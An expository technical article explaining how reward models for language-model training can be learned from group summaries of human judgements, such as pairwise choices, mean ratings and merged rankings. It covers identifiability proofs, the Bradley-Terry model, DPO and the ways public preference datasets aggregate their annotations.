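# Learning a reward model from group summaries: what mean ratings and rankings reveal when individual judgements are withheld

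## What does it mean to learn from group summaries?

Learning from group summaries means training a model to make predictions about individual items when the labels describe only groups of items. In one version, which social scientists call ecological inference, a researcher uses vote totals for each district to estimate how particular kinds of people voted. Machine-learning researchers encountered the problem in drug discovery, where a molecule can fold into many shapes and a laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds to its target but not which shape binds. Language model developers face the problem when they train reward models on human judgements, because they often have those judgements only as an average, a majority vote or a ranking.

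### Reward models and the judgements behind them

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, higher for responses that people like better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of using one, which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. They then collect human judgements of the model's outputs and fit a reward model to those judgements, typically by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and adding one that outputs a single number. Finally they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so as to maximise

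E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first stage, KL measures how far apart their distributions of responses are, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model pushed hard enough towards high reward will exploit the imperfections. Errors about what people want therefore do not stay inside the reward model.

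The judgements come in two main formats. In a pairwise choice, an annotator reads two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that such positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. In a rating, the annotator gives each response a number. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators score every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

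Each format has its own style of training, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes the two as the popular paradigms in the field. Developers with ratings use regression: they adjust the reward model until its predicted number lands close to the annotator's. Developers with pairwise choices use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))))

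Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the better response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

The textbook versions of both methods assume that the developer can see how an individual annotator judged a particular response or pair of responses.

### The aggregate-observation framework

What if the developer cannot? Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, gave the problem a general form. They start from a score that nobody gets to see. Each item X, which for a reward model is a prompt together with one response, has a latent score Z: the value that one annotator would give it, equal to the reward plus some noise for mood, haste and misreading. A function T then condenses K latent scores into one summary, and only the summary reaches the developer:

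Y = T(Z1, …, ZK), with K at least 2

Each training example is a set of items and its Y. The goal is still to predict Z for a single new item.

Zhang and colleagues list several examples of T for numerical scores: the mean or sum, the difference between two scores, the order of two scores, the smallest or largest score in the set, and the full list of scores in shuffled order. An ordinary pairwise choice gives the order of two scores, since it reports only whether Z1 is greater than Z2. Standard preference data are thus already a severe summary, reducing two scores to a single yes or no.

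Two assumptions hold the framework together. The summary depends on the responses only through their scores:

p(Y | X1, …, XK, Z1, …, ZK) = p(Y | Z1, …, ZK)

This holds automatically when somebody collects the scores first and then computes the summary by formula. It can fail when a person labels the whole set directly. For example, a reviewer grading a batch of four answers may give the batch a lower grade because all four make the same point, even though each would have earned a good score alone.

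The scores must also be independent of one another given the responses:

p(Z1, …, ZK | X1, …, XK) = p(Z1 | X1) × … × p(ZK | XK)

Four responses in a set can all be good without violating the assumption that their errors are independent, but shared noise does violate it. If one harsh annotator scores all four, the scores drop together, and a model that assumes independent errors will misjudge how much information the set's label carries. Zhang and colleagues concede that data collected group by group may break this assumption, in which case their method is a practical approximation and their theorems may not apply. They add that dependence within a set could be useful to a method built to exploit it, as with measurements averaged over one geographical region.

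Given both assumptions, training proceeds by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the parameters under which the reported summaries were most probable. The probability of a summary is the total probability of all the combinations of hidden scores that would have produced it. Suppose two responses each get a whole-number rating from 0 to 4, and the developer learns only that the ratings sum to 7. Just two combinations fit, 3 and 4 or 4 and 3, so the probability of the report is

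p1(3) · p2(4) + p1(4) · p2(3)

where p1(3) is the model's probability that the first response gets a 3, and so on. Nothing in the number 7 settles which response got the 4. That has to come from other sets in which one of the two responses, or something like it, turns up in different company. When scores are continuous the sum becomes an integral, and for some choices of T, including the mean and the order of two Gaussian scores, the integral has a simple closed form.

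### Three kinds of set

The framework doesn't specify what the K scores belong to, and this matters a great deal for preference data. Every row of the table below uses the same made-up ratings of 4, 4 and 1, and the published label is always their mean.

| What makes up the set | Hidden ratings | Published label | Where the 1 came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses A, B and C, all rated by Ana | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | C is a bad response |
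| Ana, Ben and Chloe, all rating response A | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | Chloe dislikes A |
| Three paragraphs of response D, all rated by Ana | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | D ends badly |

When a label covers a set of responses A, B and C, the developer still has the text of each one, so the reward model can make a separate prediction for each. If responses like C keep appearing in sets with low labels, the model can learn to predict a lower reward for C. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, set means are enough to recover the reward of each response.

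A panel of annotators is different, because r(x, y) doesn't depend on who is judging. The model treats the ratings from Ana, Ben and Chloe as three measurements of a single quantity. If they differ only by noise, averaging them only helps. But if Chloe gave a 1 because she wants something different from a response, the average hides her preference, and more panels summarised in the same way will never recover it. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much a summary over people can hide. In its example, two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic management, each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions about abortion could sit at the two extremes while opinions about traffic cluster near the middle.

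In two datasets with several annotators per item, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Diverging Preferences*) found that annotators diverged on which response was better in over 30% of examples, not counting cases with nothing stronger than ties and slight preferences. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, which look more like differences in taste than mistakes. Sorting the disagreements by cause took some judgement, and the three researchers who coded 50 examples from each dataset agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.58). But the frequency of disagreement does not depend on that coding, and it is high enough that treating a panel as several noisy readings of one opinion is a substantive assumption.

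Ana probably never rated the paragraphs of response D separately. She read the whole response and gave one number, so the function T is in her head, and there is no particular reason for it to be a mean. One fabricated reference in the last paragraph might lead her to rate the whole response poorly. The framework can handle such data only after somebody has guessed T. The same is true for aspects of a response, such as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists among the things that a reward model compresses into a single number.

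### What it means to recover something

Suppose two numbers, a and b, are unknown, and each report gives only their sum, with a little random error. If the truth is a = 3 and b = 1, the reports scatter around 4. The pairs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) all predict the same reports, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Such possibilities are called *observationally equivalent*. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent possibilities. Here a + b is identifiable, but a alone is not, nor is the difference a − b or even which number is larger.

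An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the truth as the data grow. The average report is a consistent estimator of a + b, but no estimator of a can be consistent on these data. On a graph with a and b as its axes, the pairs that sum to 4 form a line. A sensible estimator of (a, b) gets closer and closer to that line, though its position along the line is arbitrary and may keep changing. Such an estimator is *consistent up to an equivalence*, which is weaker than consistency but still useful.

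Zhang and colleagues state the same ideas for a model with parameters W, whose true value is W0. In their Definition 3, two parameter settings are equivalent when they have the same expected log-likelihood,

ℓ(W) = E[log p(Y | X1, …, XK; W)]

and [W0] denotes the class of all settings equivalent to the truth. Definition 4 calls an estimator consistent up to the equivalence if its distance to the nearest member of [W0] goes to zero in probability as the number of sets grows.

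Two settings can have equal expected log-likelihood and still predict different data. In the example, sums of 3 and 5 are equally far from the true value, so with symmetric Gaussian errors they have the same expected log-likelihood, but they predict different reports. This cannot happen at the maximum, because the expected log-likelihood reaches its maximum only at settings that give the data their true distribution. Every setting in [W0] is therefore observationally equivalent to the truth in the ordinary sense.

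It also helps to compare reward functions rather than parameters. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes W but not the network's predictions, so even perfect individual labels would not identify W. For set means, under the framework's assumptions, all parameters in [W0] give the same reward function. For pairwise order, the reward functions may differ by a constant.

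Proposition 5 of Zhang and colleagues shows that maximum likelihood converges to [W0] under four conditions. These are easier to understand from the argument behind them, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Every parameter setting at least some fixed distance from [W0] fits worse than [W0] on average, so its likelihood falls below that of [W0] once there are enough data. But there are infinitely many such settings, and even if each eventually falls behind, some could still be ahead by chance at any given sample size. Compactness of the parameter space rules this out. (For finitely many parameters, compact means closed and bounded.) A finite number of small balls then covers all these settings, and with high probability every setting in those balls fits worse than [W0] by some common sample size. Bounds also keep the estimate finite. If one response wins every recorded comparison,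 the likelihood keeps rising as the gap in reward grows, so without bounds no finite gap maximizes it.

A whole ball loses only if its best member loses, and this step needs the regularity conditions. Settings very close to a given one must not fit much better than it does (upper semicontinuity). The best fit within a small ball must also be measurable, with an expected value below infinity. A model that can shrink its noise level to zero may violate this, since it can put all its probability on one observed label and obtain an unbounded likelihood. The remaining condition is that the optimiser's estimate must fit the data about as well as some member of [W0] does, with a shortfall that vanishes as the data grow.

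These are mild conditions by the standards of mathematical statistics. The last may be the least likely to hold in practice, because gradient descent on a large neural network is not guaranteed to get near the best fit. The proposition also gives no rate of convergence and no limit on the size of [W0]. An estimator can satisfy it and still leave a developer with a class of reward functions that disagree about everything of interest.

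### Why the individual judgements go missing

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for working with summaries. An organisation may disclose only statistics of small groups to protect individuals, though how well this protects them is a separate question. Individual labels may not exist, as with the folding molecules, or they may cost too much.

Cost limits the collection of preference data. Miranda (2024) calls human annotation costly and time-consuming in *Hybrid preferences*, an article from the research institute Ai2, and NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators to produce the roughly 10,000 pairs of responses in HelpSteer2. But cost explains summaries over responses much better than it explains summaries over people. Asking for one grade per batch of answers saves labour, whereas someone must pay for all of a panel's votes before combining them into a majority label.

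For panels, custom is the better explanation. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of release for language datasets: one merged label per item, the distribution of labels, each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, and those labels with information about the annotators' backgrounds. They found that most datasets release a single merged label, usually a majority vote. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe the same habit in preference training, where developers assume that people's preferences are alike and merge them by majority vote or rank aggregation.

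Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators, using three datasets that kept individual labels. For recognising disgust in text, the majority label had very low agreement (a kappa below 0.3) with 27 of the 82 annotators. In a sentiment dataset, the same was true of over 450 of the 1,481 annotators. Average agreement with the majority in that dataset was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This gap was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, and the differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The researchers urged dataset developers to release annotator-level labels, preferably anonymised, and let users decide how to merge them.

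Public preference datasets vary in how far they follow that advice. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, published only summaries. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers, who also ranked rival replies to the same message. The project merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure that builds a single order from head-to-head results, and published one rank for each reply. For the ratings, the sample record on OpenAssistant's dataset page shows one value and one count per label, such as a quality of 0.416 from 3 ratings. The page does not explain the value, but it fits an average of three ratings on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, cut off after three decimals. If that is right, the same 0.416 could come from raters who nearly agreed (0.25, 0.5 and 0.5) or from raters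 who disagreed sharply (0, 0.25 and 1).

Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 comparisons between comments on the discussion site Reddit. Each comment has a net score, equal to upvotes minus downvotes plus one, and counts as preferred if it was written later than its rival but scored higher. A score of 10 may mean nine upvotes and no downvotes, or 59 upvotes and 50 downvotes. The data also break the independence assumption. As Stanford points out, voters can see the current score, and a high score attracts more positive votes. The total may therefore differ from what separate, private votes would have given.

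HelpSteer2 shows that summarizing a group's ratings can involve discarding some of them. Wang and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each response and added two more when the three disagreed strongly. They then kept the three ratings most in agreement and removed the roughly 10% of samples where annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. In total, about half of the annotations were excluded from the dataset. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.791, partly because of clearer guidelines and better quality control, and partly because ratings that disagreed were dropped. Because of this filtering, a merged score is not an estimate of what a random group of annotators would think.

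HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset from Ai2, first came out with only merged labels. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, later released the individual annotations for both with the creators' support. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four annotators each, or 41,844 annotations in all, and *RE-PO* (2025) reports that MultiPref's training portion identifies 227 annotators. MultiPref also has an official majority label, which *ResponseRank* (2025) used as its evaluation standard. A researcher can therefore train on the majority label alone and then check the result against the four individual judgements, which nobody outside the project can do with OpenAssistant's published ranks.

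## What does ordinary pairwise training recover?

A pairwise choice is a one-bit summary of two latent scores, so it doesn't record how far apart they are. Ordinary training can still recover this gap because annotators are inconsistent. Noise often reverses the choice when two responses are nearly equal but rarely when one is far better, so how often the better response wins reflects the size of the gap.

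This reasoning supposes that all annotators share one reward function and differ only by noise, an assumption that real disagreement would break.

### From noise to choice probabilities

To turn a win rate into a reward gap, a developer has to assume something about the noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 that, in its simplest form, makes each latent score equal to the reward plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference Z1 − Z2 is then also Gaussian, with mean r1 − r2 and variance 2σ². Response 1 wins when the difference is positive, so

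P(Z1 > Z2) = Φ((r1 − r2) / (√2 · σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 1 and the gap in reward is 1, the better response wins about 76% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that statisticians use for extreme values. A score with location r and scale 1 falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−(z − r))). To find the chance that response 1 wins, take the density of Z1 at z, multiply it by the probability that Z2 falls below z, and integrate over z:

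P(Z1 > Z2) = ∫ e^(r1 − z) · exp(−e^(r1 − z)) · exp(−e^(r2 − z)) dz

The substitution u = e^(−z) turns this into the integral of e^r1 · exp(−(e^r1 + e^r2) · u) over positive u, which is

e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)))

Other assumptions also lead to the Bradley-Terry training objective. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) directly assumes that the score difference has a logistic distribution, and Zhang and colleagues show that exponentially distributed scores give the same objective. A good Bradley-Terry fit is therefore no evidence about the shape of the noise in individual scores. The choice between Thurstone and Bradley-Terry usually matters little, because their predicted probabilities stay within about one percentage point of each other once their scales match.

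Training then minimises the average negative log-probability of the recorded choices. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the Bradley-Terry loss over N choices is

L(r) = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes pairwise training as logistic regression on reward differences. Each choice pushes the reward gap in the winner's favour, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite outcome. Suppose the better response wins 73% of the time and the model predicts this correctly. Each win pushes the gap up with force 0.27, and each loss pushes it down with force 0.73. Wins are more frequent in the same proportion that their pushes are weaker, so the gap stays the same on average.

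### Why reward differences are identifiable

Proposition 8 of Zhang and colleagues states that maximum likelihood on pairwise choices recovers the reward up to an additive constant, assuming Gaussian noise with the same fixed σ for every item. The proof compares the true reward function r0 with a rival r. Let p0 be the true probability that item X1 beats item X2, and p the probability under the rival. The rival's expected log-likelihood minus the truth's is

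E[p0 · log(p/p0) + (1 − p0) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p0))]

Because log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, this expression is at most E[(p − p0) + (p0 − p)], which is zero. The rival can match the truth only if p = p0 for almost every pair. And because Φ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities require equal reward differences:

r(X1) − r(X2) = r0(X1) − r0(X2)

The published proof stops here, but one more step shows that r and r0 differ by a constant. Rearranging the equation gives r(X1) − r0(X1) = r(X2) − r0(X2). Since the left side depends only on X1 and the right side only on X2, both must equal the same constant C if X1 and X2 vary independently. The logistic function is also strictly increasing, so the same argument applies to Bradley-Terry.

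The result depends on noise. If annotators were perfectly consistent, every choice probability would be 0 or 1, and every reward function that orders the responses correctly would be compatible with the data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses such a case. A language model generates N responses, a judge who never errs picks the best, and the training pair consists of the winner and another of the N responses. The better response in any pair then always wins, so Bradley-Terry training needs a bound on the reward function to keep the estimate finite.

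It also depends on knowing the noise level, because the reward gap enters the probability only after division by σ. Doubling every reward and doubling σ leaves every choice probability as it was. If σ is unknown, the data identify only the ratios of reward differences, such as whether A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. Bradley-Terry training avoids the question by setting the noise scale to 1, which makes the noise the unit in which it measures reward. Liu and colleagues describe models with a rationality parameter for each annotator, which multiplies the reward. The same ambiguity arises there: double all these parameters, halve the rewards, and nothing observable changes. (Noise that varies from one response to another causes further trouble, since a single unit no longer fits all comparisons.)

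### One free constant per prompt

In Proposition 8, X1 and X2 can be responses to different prompts, so the proposition would require annotators to judge whether a poem about autumn is better than a fix for a Python bug. In practice annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. The proof then works for each prompt separately and yields a separate constant for each, or in other words an unknown function b(x):

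r(x, y) = r0(x, y) + b(x)

Removing this freedom takes one condition per prompt. For a single pool of items, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero, which is enough. Requiring the average reward over a whole dataset to be zero would fix only the overall level, and the levels of individual prompts could still shift relative to one another. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so it will assign each prompt some level anyway, but the architecture and training determine that level at least as much as the annotators do.

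None of this affects the policy that comes out of the final stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the KL-regularised objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(b(x)/τ) for every response. It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel.

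Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that the paper introduces, relies on this cancellation to train the language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. That difference can then be used in the Bradley-Terry loss, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, every class of reward functions differing only by some b(x) contains exactly one of the form τ · log(π/π_ref). DPO therefore fixes b(x) without excluding any optimal policy.

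The constant can still cause problems in conventional reinforcement learning. If every response to some prompt has a reward near 100, training strongly raises the probability of whichever response it samples, and these effects cancel only on average. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the resulting high variance can make training unstable, which is why developers subtract a baseline from the reward.

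In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and τ is 1. The three reward functions below are observationally equivalent because the third is paired with twice the Gumbel noise scale.

| | Original | Five added | Doubled, with doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B and C | 2, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 5 | 4, 2, 0 |
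| A beats B | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A beats C | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Optimal policy for A, B and C | 53%, 29%, 18% | 53%, 29%, 18% | 80%, 16%, 4% |
| Responses with reward above 1.5 | A | A, B and C | A and B |

Adding five to every reward does not change the policy, but doubling every reward makes it more extreme. A developer can undo the doubling by setting τ to 2. Anyone who tunes τ by looking at the resulting model therefore compensates for the unknown scale without estimating it.

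The uses in the last row depend on b(x). Examples are showing an answer only if its reward exceeds 1.5, and keeping the highest-scoring prompt-response pairs in a large collection as training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) names two more, routing (deciding which model should handle a request) and safety gating, and recommends adding a calibration layer that converts rewards into probabilities. That layer would need absolute judgements to train on, and it would have to take the prompt into account, because a conversion based on the reward alone cannot correct an offset that differs between prompts. Comparing two models' average rewards is safe as long as both answer the same prompts, because b(x) then cancels from the difference.

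### Which pairs to compare

Annotators need not compare every pair of responses. Suppose they never compare A with C, but A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each result implies a reward gap of about 1, so A's reward is about 2 higher than C's and A should beat C 88% of the time. (Thurstone's model would predict 89% from the same data.) If annotators compared C with neither A nor B, the comparisons would not determine C's reward relative to theirs. Every response must be connected to every other by a chain of comparisons. Otherwise, the rewards in each connected group can be shifted by a separate constant, even within one prompt.

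*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores attempts by AI coding agents at the same task without comparing every pair. For eight attempts, its tournament-style schedule compares 20 of the 28 possible pairs and uses the results to fit Bradley-Terry scores. Seven well-chosen pairs would be enough to connect all eight attempts, but the extra comparisons reduce the error when outcomes are noisy.

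Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and most responses never recur. What connects the comparisons is then the reward model's internal representation of the text. Liu and colleagues work through the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), with φ taken from the language model and the weights η unknown. A comparison carries information about η only in the direction of Δφ, the difference between the two responses' features. If both responses in every pair had the same length, the data would contain nothing about how much people value length. The amount of information, in the statistical sense of Fisher information, is

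p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match, about 0.05 when p is 95% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. For equal feature differences, an even match is therefore worth about five comparisons of the second kind, or 25 of the third.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs, and both contain the factor tr(I · Σ⁺), which depends on which pairs are chosen. Here Σ measures how thoroughly the chosen pairs test each direction in the model's parameter space, Σ⁺ is its (pseudo)inverse, and I measures how much each direction affects the policy. The factor is large when the pairs barely test a direction that strongly affects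 the policy. The bounds assume that the pairs cover every identifiable direction to some extent, since otherwise labelling more pairs chosen in the same way would not eliminate the shortfall.

In simulations, choosing pairs to minimise this factor worked better than choosing them uniformly. Choosing pairs that the reference policy was likely to produce worked poorly and hardly improved with more labels. Han and colleagues also tested their design on the Anthropic-HH dataset, selecting 80,400 or 96,480 of its 160,800 pairs to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 judged the resulting models better than models trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. The gain may not carry over to much larger models, which they did not test.

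Best-of-N data involve a different trade-off. As N grows, the winner comes from nearer the top of the quality range, so the gap between winner and loser widens but comparisons among middling responses become rare. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. Their preference for wide gaps can be reconciled with the p(1 − p) rule because the two can serve different goals. A few lopsided comparisons are enough to show which response is better, but many are needed to estimate how much better it is.

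The size of the learned gaps in such data can be an artefact of how the responses are sampled. In a variant where the losing response is an independent draw from the language model, Pukdee and colleagues show that training recovers the logarithm of how much more likely a response is to be the best of N draws than to be a single draw. With many possible responses, each individually unlikely, this is roughly (N − 1) · log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better. The responses are still ordered correctly, but the gap between the best and the median grows from about 0.7 for N = 2 to 2.8 for N = 5, even though people's preferences are the same.

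The choice of pairs also matters when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the reward function whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with probability 70%. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, but if A against B is the most common comparison, A gets a higher reward than B. Even when the model is right, the guarantee covers only the pairs that annotators might see.

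This last limit matters because a language model in training may start to produce responses unlike any in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that methods such as DPO, when they learn from a fixed dataset, need it to cover the responses of every policy they might consider. Online methods, which generate new responses during training, need coverage only of the best policy's responses.

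Preference training therefore needs to recover r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) for every prompt and every pair of responses the language model might produce. A group summary can lose the overall reward level of every prompt without changing the optimal policy. But if it loses the differences between responses to the same prompt, no choice of τ or b(x) can recover them.

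## Can rewards be recovered from the mean score of a set of responses?

Rewards can be recovered from mean scores if the sets mix responses in the right way. A mean hides which response earned which score, but a response that appears in several sets, alongside different responses, affects many means, and together these can reveal its reward. Set means can even provide more information than pairwise choices, because they also determine the overall level of reward for each prompt. If the sets are badly mixed, however, even an unlimited number of means may not be enough to determine which of two systems gives better responses.

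### The proof for random sets

In the Gaussian model of Zhang and colleagues, every latent score equals the reward plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If r0 is the true reward function and each X is a prompt with one response, the mean of K scores has the distribution

Y ~ N((r0(X1) + … + r0(XK)) / K, σ²/K)

Their Proposition 7 states that maximum likelihood estimation from the mean scores of sets of responses is consistent, and that it recovers the reward with no unknown additive constant. They prove this by considering which other reward functions r could fit the data as well as the true reward r0 does. Let D(X) = r(X) − r0(X) be the error of r.

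The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so r and r0 are observationally equivalent only if they predict Y with the same expected squared error. The gap between Y and the rival's prediction has two parts, the noise in Y and the average of D over the set. The noise has mean zero whichever responses are in the set, so the product of the two parts averages to zero. That leaves the rival with an expected squared error of

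σ²/K + E[(D(X1) + … + D(XK))²] / K²

The true reward function has an error of only σ²/K, so the rival can match it only if the expectation in the second term is zero. Multiplying out the square gives K terms of the form D(Xi)² and K(K − 1) products of the form D(Xi) · D(Xj). If the responses in a set are independent draws from one distribution, each product has the expected value (E[D])², and the condition becomes

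K · E[D²] + K(K − 1) · (E[D])² = 0

Neither term can be negative. E[D²] must therefore be zero, which means that D is zero for almost every response.

With pairwise choices, D could be any constant. With means, a constant error of 1 would shift every predicted mean by 1, and the data would expose it. Rearranging the formula shows how visible each kind of error is. The average squared gap between the set means that r and r0 predict is

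Var(D)/K + (E[D])²

An error in the overall level shows up in full, while errors in the differences between responses partly cancel within a set, so that only 1/K of their variance remains. In sets of four, three quarters of it disappears. Since the optimal policy depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, set means are most informative about the part of the reward that policy training does not need. (This affects how many sets a developer needs.)

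The argument about squared errors requires only that the noise average to zero for every set of responses, so non-Gaussian noise with this property would lead to the same reward function. A developer does not need to know σ either. Doubling every reward would double the expected means, which would then no longer match the data, so the rating scale determines the scale of the rewards. In pairwise training, that scale has to come from the noise. If annotators were perfectly consistent, pairwise training could recover only the order of the rewards, while set means would become easier to use.

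### How the assembly of sets matters

Most of the work in the proof is done by the assumption that a set consists of independent draws from one distribution. Without it, the proof requires only that the errors D add up to zero in every set that can occur, and positive and negative errors might cancel. A standard formula shows when they do. If D has the same variance for every response in a set and the same correlation ρ for any two of them, the variance of the sum is

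K · Var(D) · (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Grouping similar responses tends to make ρ positive, which makes errors easier to see. At ρ = 1, the set mean is as informative about the reward as one member's own score. Deliberately varying the responses within a set can make ρ negative, which makes errors harder to see. The variance falls to zero at ρ = −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for pairs. This can happen when a developer always pairs one short answer with one long answer, because a rival that adds a point to every short answer and subtracts a point from every long one predicts exactly the same means.

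Sets are seldom random in practice. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of voters grouped by region and advertising data grouped by category. They study classifiers that learn from the share of each class in a set. They allow any rule for forming sets, as long as the labels are independent given the items. The true classifier is then among the best-fitting ones, but they leave the question of when a learner will converge to it for future work.

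Preference data have an obvious structure of their own, since the K responses in a set usually answer the same prompt. They are then not independent, because responses to an easy prompt all tend to score well. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this case, but their argument extends to it one prompt at a time. If the K responses are independent draws from one language model given the prompt x, then equivalence requires

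K · E[D² | x] + K(K − 1) · (E[D | x])² = 0

for almost every prompt. So D is again zero for almost every response that the language model might give, and the free function b(x) that pairwise data leave open disappears. Sampling one model K times with the same settings satisfies the assumption. Discarding near-duplicates, or keeping only the best and the worst of a larger batch, violates it.

This result assumes unlimited data, but a real dataset may have only one set per prompt. Suppose a prompt's only set has a mean of 3. A reward model that can adjust b(x) freely for each prompt can match that mean whatever differences it predicts between the responses. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because b(x) cancels before training starts. With means, the developer needs either several different sets per prompt or a reward model that cannot adjust b(x) freely for each prompt.

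### One response from each system

Now suppose that K systems each answer every prompt once, and the publisher reports the mean score for each prompt. The responses may still be independent given the prompt, but they no longer come from one distribution. Let D1 be the rival's error on the first system's response, and so on. Repeating the calculation for this design gives the condition

Var(D1) + … + Var(DK) + (E[D1] + … + E[DK])² = 0

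where all the variances and expectations are for a given prompt. Each error must be constant across the responses that one system might give, and the K constants must sum to zero. Nothing forces each constant to be zero separately.

In the example below, the second reward function adds 2 to every response from system A and subtracts 2 from every response from system C.

| | Original rewards | With offsets of +2, 0 and −2 |
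|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, responses of A, B and C | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Published mean for prompt 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, responses of A, B and C | 1, 1, 4 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Published mean for prompt 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average reward of A, B and C | 1.5, 2, 4 | 3.5, 2, 2 |

System C is best under the original rewards, but system A is best once the offsets are added. More prompts would not help, because the offsets cancel for every prompt.

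A reward model's only input is text, so it can add such offsets only if it can identify which system wrote a response. This is often possible because language models have distinctive styles. If two systems could both have written the same response, the rival's error on it would have to equal both systems' constants, so the two systems could not have different offsets. Such overlaps are probably rare in long answers, and only the few sets that contain an ambiguous response would provide evidence against the offsets.

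How much this error matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. The means still identify the difference in reward between two responses that the same system might give to the same prompt. If one of the K systems serves as the reference policy, all its responses to a prompt have the same error, which cancels from the optimal policy just as b(x) does. But a developer who wants to choose the best system, or to train one system on the best answers of the others, needs the differences between systems, which cannot be recovered from the means.

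Statisticians who design experiments have long known the same fact. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) explains that a randomised complete block design includes every treatment in every block, for example every fertiliser in every field, so all the information about treatments is in comparisons within blocks and none is in the block totals. This design is the best for comparing systems directly, but if only the block averages are released, they contain no information about how the systems differ.

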